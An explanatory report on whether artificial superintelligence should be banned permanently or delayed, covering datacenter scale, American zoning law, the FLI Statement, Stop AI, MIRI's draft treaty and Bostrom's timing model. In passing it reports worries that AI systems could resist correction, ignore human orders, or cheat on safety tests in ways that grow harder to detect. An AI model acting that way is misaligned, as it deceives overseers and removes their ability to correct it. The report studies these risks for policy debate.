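# Whether to build superintelligent AI never or later, and datacenter zoning as a way to slow it

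## Superintelligence, computing power and how zoning works

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people want nobody ever to build it. Others would accept it later, once researchers know how to make it safe or society has had time to prepare. Both groups look for ways to slow the leading AI companies now. Those companies depend on datacenters, which are very large buildings full of computers, so land-use law is one possible way to slow them. One zoning proposal would allow datacenters only in districts that mix homes and businesses, where the largest ones would be hard to build. This report covers whether superintelligence should be built never or later, and whether zoning is a sensible way to slow it for people who hold either view.

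### Frontier AI and the worry about its successors

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. At the end of 2026 these systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data. They now work as agents that write and run code, operate other software and carry out long tasks with many steps. *Data Insights*, a series from the research organization Epoch AI, reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026. In August 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The series also reports that researchers' use of coding agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has recently doubled about every month. None of these systems is superintelligent in the sense above.

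Developers train a model by rewarding the behavior they want, but they cannot yet reliably tell what aims the finished model has acquired. People can usually catch and correct a system that is weaker than they are. A future system that outdid them at everything, including planning, persuasion and hacking, might resist correction, and some researchers count human extinction among the possible results. The OpenAI figure matters because people have less time to notice trouble when AI does more of the research behind the next AI. So far, harm from existing models is harder to find in broad statistics. Polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had suffered a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring about present models but provides little evidence about systems that do not exist yet.

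### Why computing power is a point of leverage

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments on them and serve them to users. It comes from specialized chips packed tightly into racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 processors in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary datacenter rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air.

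Building a datacenter campus, a site with one or more buildings full of servers, requires permits, whereas people can email an idea for a better training method or copy software at almost no cost without one. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI estimated that it would need $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and around two years to build. A company also can't easily hide such a site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how its staff find sites and estimate their capacity from permit documents and satellite pictures of the chillers. The world's compute is also fairly concentrated, with the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* holding an estimated 44% of it by September 2026.

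SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest campus in Epoch AI's current data, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which the AI company Anthropic uses, follows with 1,037 MW, and Stargate Abilene has 824 MW. The order changes quickly, and in early November New Carlisle still led Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These figures are outside estimates, and about four in five should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Together, the 99 sites Epoch AI now covers have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The biggest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

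Epoch AI found that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The single-site record was about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.475 million.

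Developers can reduce their use of land more easily than their use of power. Epoch AI measured the Abilene campus at 3.5 square kilometers and Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana, at 11. At Abilene, the buildings for computing equipment cover only about a tenth of the site. Colossus 1, an older campus in Memphis, has more than a quarter of Abilene's computing capacity on 0.39 square kilometers, a ninth of Abilene's area. A developer short of land can evidently build much more densely than most now do.

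Zoning has several weaknesses as a way to slow AI. Datacenters can be far from their users, because a signal takes only about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, Epoch AI estimates, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A company refused in one county can therefore try another state or country, as long as it can find power there. It can also split a training run across several smaller sites, although a single large site makes it easier to train a more capable model, and each additional site needs its own approval and adds points of failure. In late 2025 Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that training at a single site would remain normal for two more years. Limits on datacenters would also affect much more than frontier AI. Epoch AI points out that a good part of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs and is used for such things as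 biology, robotics and recommender systems. How much a shortage of compute would delay AI is a separate question.

### How American zoning works

American states have the power to regulate land use and delegate much of it to cities, towns and counties, though some delegate more than others. *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026), a guide to datacenters from the National Association of Counties (NACo), warns that a county's authority over siting may be limited or shared, depending on the state. A local zoning code consists of a map and a text. The map divides the territory into use districts, typically residential, commercial and industrial, with subdivisions of each. The text lists what owners may build in each district and sets standards for matters such as height and setback (the distance a building must keep from the property line).

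Suppose a company wants to build a datacenter on a field it owns. If the zoning code makes datacenters a by-right use in that district, the local planning staff check the company's plans against fixed standards and must issue the permit if the plans meet them. Lovelady's guide to North Carolina practice, *Types of Development Decisions*, classes this as an administrative decision. The law requires no hearing or notice to the neighbors, because the public could comment when the elected council adopted the code.

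The code may instead list datacenters as a conditional use. The company then needs a conditional use permit, which some places call a special use permit or special exception. Depending on the place, the board of adjustment (an appointed body that hears appeals and exceptions), the planning board or the elected governing body decides whether to grant it. The hearing resembles a trial, with sworn witnesses and expert evidence. The applicant must commonly show that the project agrees with the community's long-range plan, suits the area, and won't harm public health and safety or lower neighboring property values. Lovelady explains that if the applicant shows this and opponents respond only with general fears, the board has to approve the permit, though it can attach conditions such as a noise limit. An objection to superintelligence as such would fit these criteria badly.

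A variance exempts a single property from a zoning rule. The board of adjustment grants one when strict enforcement would cause the owner unnecessary hardship. Most variances concern dimensions, such as setbacks, but a use variance lets an owner use the property in a way the code forbids in that district. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Allowable Uses for each District* describes use variances as rare, so a datacenter developer could hardly count on one.

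If the district does not allow datacenters at all, the company's main remaining option is to get the law changed, either by having its land rezoned or by having the text of the zoning ordinance amended. The city council or county board decides after a recommendation from the planning board and a public hearing. This is a political decision, so members may vote for what they think the community needs, and courts seldom overturn the result if it is reasonable and rests on land-use grounds. In a conditional rezoning, the council or board and the applicant agree on terms for one project.

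The governing body also creates overlay districts, areas where extra zoning rules apply. According to the *Zoning Cheatsheet* from Frederick County, Maryland, the underlying zone stays in force and the overlay supplements or modifies it. Frederick County uses an overlay to confine datacenters to a specific part of the county, and Prince William County, Virginia, uses one to steer them toward land that already has the infrastructure.

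Mixed-use zoning places homes, shops and offices together in one district or project, and again the governing body adopts it. A planned development district is similar, but it is custom-made for one area. Meredith and Nusser, a lawyer and a planner, recommend it for complex projects because it can combine uses that ordinary zoning would treat as incompatible. Mixed-use rules usually permit or reward the mix. *Overlay District*, a resource page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), mentions transit overlays in Vermont that grant incentives for compact mixed development within walking distance of a stop. A rule that every datacenter be built with homes and shops would go further by making the mix compulsory.

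A moratorium halts new approvals or construction, usually for a set time or until a stated event. Local governments impose most moratoriums, but a state legislature can impose one statewide. *Data centers are here, and more are coming* (Gordon, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Smart Growth America, describes communities that use the pause to write better rules.

### *Euclid v. Ambler* and the return of mixed use

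The constitutional basis for zoning dates from 1926, when Euclid, Ohio, won an appeal over its zoning ordinance. Euclid, a partly rural village beside Cleveland with fewer than 10,000 people, had adopted the ordinance in November 1922. The Ambler Realty Company was holding 68 acres there for industry, and estimated that the land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industrial use but $2,500 for housing. Ambler argued that the village had deprived it of property without due process, and a federal trial judge agreed. According to Case Western Reserve University's history of the case, the village might have lost on appeal too if Alfred Bettman of Cincinnati had not asked for a rehearing and filed a persuasive brief supporting the village.

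The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Village of Euclid, Ohio v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), with three justices dissenting. Justice Sutherland reasoned from nuisance law, under which whether a use is acceptable depends on its surroundings. He compared a nuisance to "a pig in the parlor," something perfectly acceptable in a farmyard but not in a house. Judges had to leave a zoning classification to the legislators if its merits were fairly debatable. To win, an owner had to show the rule was clearly arbitrary and had no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare.

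Ambler also complained that zoning would only drive industry onto other land. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a village may steer development within its own borders, even if some of it ends up elsewhere. But the Court did not rule out cases where the general public interest would so far outweigh the municipality's that the municipality could not stand in the way. A town that refuses a datacenter today can cite its right to steer development, though anyone who wants to override the refusal will invoke this exception.

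Euclid's zoning code kept factories away from houses but allowed houses in the industrial zone. Its most restrictive district allowed little besides single-family houses, and each of the other five allowed everything the previous one did and more. Many later codes also barred housing from industrial zones, and suburbs grew up where people drove between home, shops and offices. The writer Jane Jacobs criticized this pattern in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), arguing that streets stay safe and lively when different uses bring people out at different hours. Planners later also objected to the cost of all the driving and to the loss of homes that could have been built on land zoned only for commerce. Offices and shops had always been easier to live beside than the heavy industry of the 1920s, and many councils put mixed-use districts back into their codes.

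### Where datacenters fit in the codes

The American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* reports that relatively few zoning codes contain explicit rules for datacenters. If a code doesn't define them, planners may classify a datacenter under a broad category such as warehousing, light industry or public utilities, as Nichols (2025) explains in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Gordon, most local governments classify them as industrial. No category fits well. NACo observes that a datacenter can look just like an office building from the street but operates more like a factory. It also employs far fewer people than an office building or factory of the same size.

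How a zoning code classifies a datacenter determines how it gets approved. If the code treats a datacenter as a warehouse and allows warehouses by right, a campus that draws 100 MW or more can go ahead on staff approval alone. Nichols warns that residents may not hear of it until the bulldozers arrive. Fairfax County, Virginia, allows datacenters in most of its commercial and industrial districts, but requires a discretionary permit above 40,000 square feet of floor area in commercial districts and 80,000 in industrial ones. One of the planned buildings at Abilene has about 485,000 square feet, six times the higher threshold. A county can therefore require a hearing for every frontier-scale project while exempting small server halls, and the ordinance doesn't need to mention AI.

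Other places have tightened their codes since. Brainerd, Minnesota, forbids datacenters unless its planning commission approves a conditional use permit, and Phoenix now defines datacenters in its code and restricts where they can be built. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, a guide from a research group critical of the industry, recommends such changes to local governments as a key way to limit datacenters. Many of the new rules keep datacenters away from homes. Setbacks from residential property are typically 200 to 500 feet, according to NACo, and can be much longer near transit stations, where communities want to keep land for dense housing and shops.

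A local zoning code often governs little beyond the building and its site. State bodies may decide on the transmission lines and substations, and Nichols counts more than 20 states that remove large solar or wind projects from local control. A council can therefore vote on a datacenter's server halls while another authority decides on its power supply.

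## Banning superintelligence for good or until it is safe

The protest group Stop AI makes one of the plainest demands for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is the best-known demand for a conditional ban, which governments could lift once stated conditions were met.

### The two demands

Stop AI is a civil disobedience group that blocks roads and barricades the entrances of AI companies. In an undated proposal, it asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI." The group argues that nobody can get experimental evidence that such a system will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it." It wants to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent than any one human across all domains, because it expects AGI to become superintelligence quickly.

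Stop AI's detailed demands go much further. Governments would destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, disband the companies devoted to making such models, and outlaw AI-generated text, images, video and sound. They would also limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The limit would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, about what GPT-4 took to train, and eventually fall to 10¹². A laptop can do 10¹² operations within seconds, so the lower limit would rule out nearly every useful neural network. The group apparently confused total operations with operations per second, since it compares this limit with the speed of IBM's old Watson computer.

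The 30-word Statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until two conditions hold: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in." A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." The text doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how to measure buy-in. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defends this vagueness in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks experts and legislators should work out the wording once people have agreed that they want a ban.

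An unusual range of people signed the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Tegmark invited the chief executive of every US frontier AI company to sign, and none did. By late July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The true total is unclear, because a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site had shown 134,015 in June.

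The signatories do not all read the Statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed, yet he argues for preventing superintelligence outright in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far." Because the Statement's demand is conditional, it can evidently attract people who would disagree about whether to build superintelligence if researchers met the conditions.

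The institute published a US poll alongside the Statement. In the poll, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the result. According to a comment in plex's (2025) forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence*, the 5% had endorsed "fast, unregulated development," which people can reject without opposing superintelligence. The institute's release also doesn't separate people who want superintelligence never built from those who want it delayed until it is safe.

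### The case for never

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot control a superintelligence even in principle. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under the strictest control would stop at once, even in the middle of a highway. A car with more judgment would pull over somewhere safe, or guess that the passenger wanted a restroom and drive to one. A car with complete discretion would ignore orders and go wherever it calculated the passenger would be best off. The passenger has less control as the car relies more on its own judgment, and Yampolskiy thinks no point on this scale offers both safety and control. He adds that people can't fully explain, predict or verify the behavior of something much smarter than they are.

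He also points out that no machine can obey an order to disobey. This is true but proves little, since employees cannot obey such an order either, and managers can still direct them. Verification is limited because, as computer scientists have proved, no general method can decide how every possible program will behave. But engineers can still prove things about particular programs that they designed with proof in mind. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could be designed this way, and today's models, which consist of billions of opaque numbers produced by training, certainly are not. The trade-off between judgment and control is harder to escape. Even a benevolent superintelligence would presumably make most of the important decisions, because its decisions would be better.

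Some people would refuse superintelligence for that reason alone, because they think humans should keep authority over their own future. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls such AI "inherently uncontrollable" and compares it to a second species, which might treat people well but would control the future either way. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, systems that lack at least one of the three properties but can still speed up medicine and science. To keep AI within these limits, he proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run models, and strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems.

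The argument from authority doesn't depend on whether the technology is safe, so no laboratory result could refute it. But it doesn't quite justify a permanent ban, because later generations are human too, and a ban that nobody could lift would take the decision away from them. Aguirre accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, provided that it has the science and institutions to do so safely and decides as a whole. Reversibility still favors refusing in the meantime, because people can change their minds after a refusal but probably can't undo the creation of something that outthinks them.

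A more practical argument for a permanent ban is that interested parties would game any condition for lifting it. AI companies employ many of the researchers whose agreement would count as scientific consensus, and they can pay for advertising to win public support. The AI systems might also cheat on safety tests. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that this cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable. Stop AI would guard against gaming by staffing a federal agency with experts who don't benefit from AI and already believe that nobody can solve the control problem. Experts chosen that way would not judge contrary evidence fairly. A permanent ban would not stop the companies from lobbying either, since a legislature can repeal it as easily as it can declare a condition met.

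### The case for waiting

Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI reject a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. But in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds." They expect such minds could cure cancer and the diseases of aging far sooner than human scientists could. In their view, AI companies present a false choice between gambling on those benefits now and giving them up forever.

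If superintelligence is delayed, people will die of diseases that a safe one might have cured. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an unsafe one would kill the same people along with everybody else. They recommend biomedical research, narrow AI for medicine, and brain preservation for those who would otherwise die too soon. Their reply holds if catastrophe is nearly certain. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many researchers put the risk of extinction nearer 10%. At 10%, the lives lost through delay have to be weighed against the risk, a trade-off that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modeled. Brain preservation does not remove this trade-off, because nobody has ever revived a preserved person.

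The other argument for waiting rather than banning superintelligence for good is that a permanent ban would become harder to enforce. If science continues as normal, building a superintelligence gets easier every decade, so the authorities must watch more and more people and computers to prevent it. They could avoid this surveillance only by stopping scientific progress in general. Some supporters of a long pause regard either outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity would lose most of its potential. They would accept a moratorium of years or decades only if it eventually ended.

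According to figures from Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10¹⁹ in ten years, which a good gaming computer could do in a few days, and inspecting datacenters would be useless. Defenders of an indefinite ban answer that governments could slow the relevant research while leaving most science alone, and that monitors with better technology, perhaps including narrow AI, could stay ahead of people trying to evade them. They also doubt that a flourishing future requires every possible technology, and they may be right. But monitors would have to stay ahead forever under an indefinite ban, and only until researchers solve the safety problem under a conditional one.

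### Objections to any prohibition

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require an organization with essentially unchecked power, which might be as dangerous as the technology. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the demand that developers prove it safe first, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

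Ball's preference for a permanent ban makes more sense if "never" is a statement of values, like early declarations against slavery, and "until" is a rule that someone has to administer. A conditional ban needs a body to decide what counts as proof of safety and who may do the dangerous experiments that supply it. That body would then control access to the most powerful technology in the world. But enforcing a permanent ban would also require inspectors and a definition of what is banned, so Ball's argument supports one only if no one tries to enforce it. Others replied to him that governments already ban unsafe products without creating a world authority, but those products mostly harm the countries that allow them, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone.

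In the replies to Tegmark's post, an OpenAI employee argued that a ban would lead companies or nations to develop superintelligence in secret. He also said that nobody has an agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what separates work toward it from other AI work. Secrecy is a serious worry for a ban on research, which a few people can do in private. It is less of a worry for limits on the largest training runs, because those runs need campuses that outsiders can find on satellite pictures. Another participant answered that a ban need not be a law. In the 1970s, molecular biologists agreed to put off some recombinant DNA experiments until they had safety guidelines, and they kept to the agreement. They had far less money at stake than AI companies do, and many fewer people had to agree.

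One critic would have signed the Statement's clause about safety but objected to its demand for public buy-in. This person did not want a vote to settle this kind of question, and listed things that were once unpopular and turned out well, such as the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws. Someone replied that "buy-in" need not mean a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a say. If scientists agreed that a system was safe but most people still didn't want it, the Statement would keep the prohibition in place.

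### Whether the difference matters yet

Tegmark had divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. Raemon, a LessWrong user, objected that this ignored the difference between never building it and not building it until it's safe. One participant replied that the difference has no consequences for now, because supporters of either position "give the same prescriptions within the actionable timeframe." Another thought they mostly recommend the same things at present but disagreed in principle, because people who want superintelligence eventually might refuse to support actions that would greatly reduce the chance of its ever existing. A third thought it misguided to argue during an emergency about whether a ban should last 5, 10 or 20 years or forever, and pointed out that later governments can lift any ban.

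Several of them used campaign groups as examples. One commenter said that PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier development until it is safe, regards itself and Stop AI as "on exactly the same team." The two groups would diverge only after they had won a moratorium and had to decide what came next. PauseAI is also listed as an endorser of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as is ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a prohibition. The declaration, which is reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the Statement's two conditions almost word for word. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti rejects merely slowing development. He argues that a slower path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat it would pose once built, which is true unless people use the extra time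 to make it safer.

American legislators have since put both aims in one bill. The bill, which Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026), would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their right to exist. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That is fairly cautious support for a permanent law, and it fits the view that the two camps can work together for now.

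The bill's definition of superintelligence is a reason to doubt that view. It covers AI that merely equals human cognitive ability in a wide variety of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas the Statement's signatories mean AI that outperforms everyone at essentially everything. A court could plausibly apply the bill's definition to the best systems of late 2026 or their immediate successors. A permanent ban with that threshold would cover many systems that people who want to wait might want to allow within a few years, so they have to decide now whether they can accept it.

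In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security through its ability to neutralize or circumvent human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors," the inputs that could contribute to building such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance because bills from individual members rarely become law without government backing.

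### A conditional ban in detail

Another critic in the LessWrong thread complained that Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide treaty but left its details to the reader. The following month, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a draft agreement as one form that the Statement's prohibition could take. The United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit other countries with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Both countries are needed because, Scher and colleagues estimate, an American pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

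The agreement would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute. It is also a tenth of Stop AI's opening figure. But people could keep using existing models, which Stop AI would destroy. The coalition would also make exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

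Intelligence agencies and police would enforce the limit by locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Large datacenters would stay open, but inspectors would check in person that their chips were running old models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices would take over these checks once engineers had built them. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project.

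Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on computation obsolete. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. They concede in the draft that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralize AI infrastructure, but argue that on the present course one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, if anyone controls it at all. This is a good argument for people who expect superintelligence soon, but a poor one for those who think it is many decades away, since they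 would see only the surveillance.

The ban would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible criteria include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. According to the draft, this could take decades, and five years would probably not be enough.

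These conditions may be very hard to meet. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake, yet researchers would have to build their record on weaker ones. If nobody accepts success with weak systems as evidence about strong ones, the conditional ban becomes permanent in practice. Some researchers at AI companies hope to avoid this problem by having advanced AI do the alignment research. The draft rules this out for now, on the grounds that the early systems might not be trustworthy and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Supporters of waiting therefore disagree about which safety research to allow. The question hardly arises under Stop AI's plan, which would leave safety researchers no general-purpose models to study.

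The draft also shows how much risk people will accept to keep superintelligence possible. It leaves the world's AI chips and chip factories intact, and acknowledges that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give other countries much longer to intervene. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist has little reason to keep that hardware apart from the usefulness of current AI, while someone who wants to wait also needs it for the eventual safe project. Refusing permission for new datacenters is milder than dismantling the hardware, because the existing campuses and chip factories remain and construction can resume when the rules change.

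## Proposals to build superintelligence later

People who would eventually accept superintelligence have to decide how long to wait and what should end the wait. A philosopher, a group of forecasters, the leaders of two AI companies and an investor published answers in 2026. The waits they propose range from weeks to more than a decade, so a way of slowing AI development that suits one plan can be useless or harmful for another.

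### Bostrom's calculation of the best delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right aims could cure disease and reverse aging. He asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest and best lives on average, deliberately leaving out future generations.

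In his simplest comparison, Bostrom weighs launching superintelligence at once against never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everybody, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

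Waiting makes sense if it gives researchers time to reduce the danger. Suppose that waiting t years lowers the chance of catastrophe from p to q. In Bostrom's model people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year until the launch, so a share s = e^(−t/40) of them survive the wait, and they then face the smaller risk q. Waiting gives more expected years of life than launching now if

s × (1 − q) × 1,400 + (1 − s) × 40 > (1 − p) × 1,400.

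The second term, which is small, counts the years people live during the wait. About 12% of people die during a five-year wait, so with a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worth it only if the risk falls below about 10%. About 22% die during a ten-year wait. On this measure that is worse than a 20% chance of killing everyone, so even perfect safety wouldn't justify waiting ten years.

But these numbers overstate the harm of waiting. Bostrom's constant rate of one in 40 is 2.5% a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. His rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, because most people die old. At the actual rate, about 4% of the people now alive would die during a five-year wait, and waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 20% to about 17%.

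Bostrom's own figures for the best wait assume that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
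| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The model implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch (1/40 and 1/1,400) and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the launch should come at a risk of 19%. A starting risk of 20% is only slightly higher, so the wait is only eight months. Fast progress also gives short waits, because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress gives no wait unless the risk is extreme, because people would die waiting for little improvement. Using the actual death rate instead of one in 40 lengthens the eight-month wait to roughly ten years, so the model's short waits depend heavily on that simplification.

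Bostrom then assumes that people care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, while dying soon is nearly as bad as before, so the best waits in his model get longer. For a risk of 50% that falls 1% a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years. If the risk isn't falling at all, it is best never to launch. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, launching at once is again best in both cases. Bostrom also assumes that people are averse to gambling with their lives, which lengthens the waits somewhat. Even then, with a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

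A later version of the model separates the years before the technology exists from a pause just before full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest right after developers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it in the research. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and once it exists the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and much more slowly afterwards. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would fit Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They would skip the five years entirely and pause for 1.3 years in both cases.

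Bostrom's pause would therefore start late, last months or a few years, and end when tests of the finished system came out well. Limits on new datacenters can't be timed that way. A large campus takes around two years to build, so refusing one today affects how much compute a company has two years from now, whatever the test results are by then. Bostrom says taxes on datacenters would probably slow AI a little. Under his model, that slowing would usually be a drawback unless the starting risk is very high.

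Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come so early that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. The work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. A compute overhang, or unused potential, could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. The pause could also become a permanent ban, which he would regard as an enormous loss.

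Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected most to its counting only people now alive. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. This reader thought the choice of ethics settled the answer in advance and the tables added little. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this is the correct moral view, only one component of a more plausible one, and that studying the components separately helps. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. The reader answered that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people now alive stayed happy.

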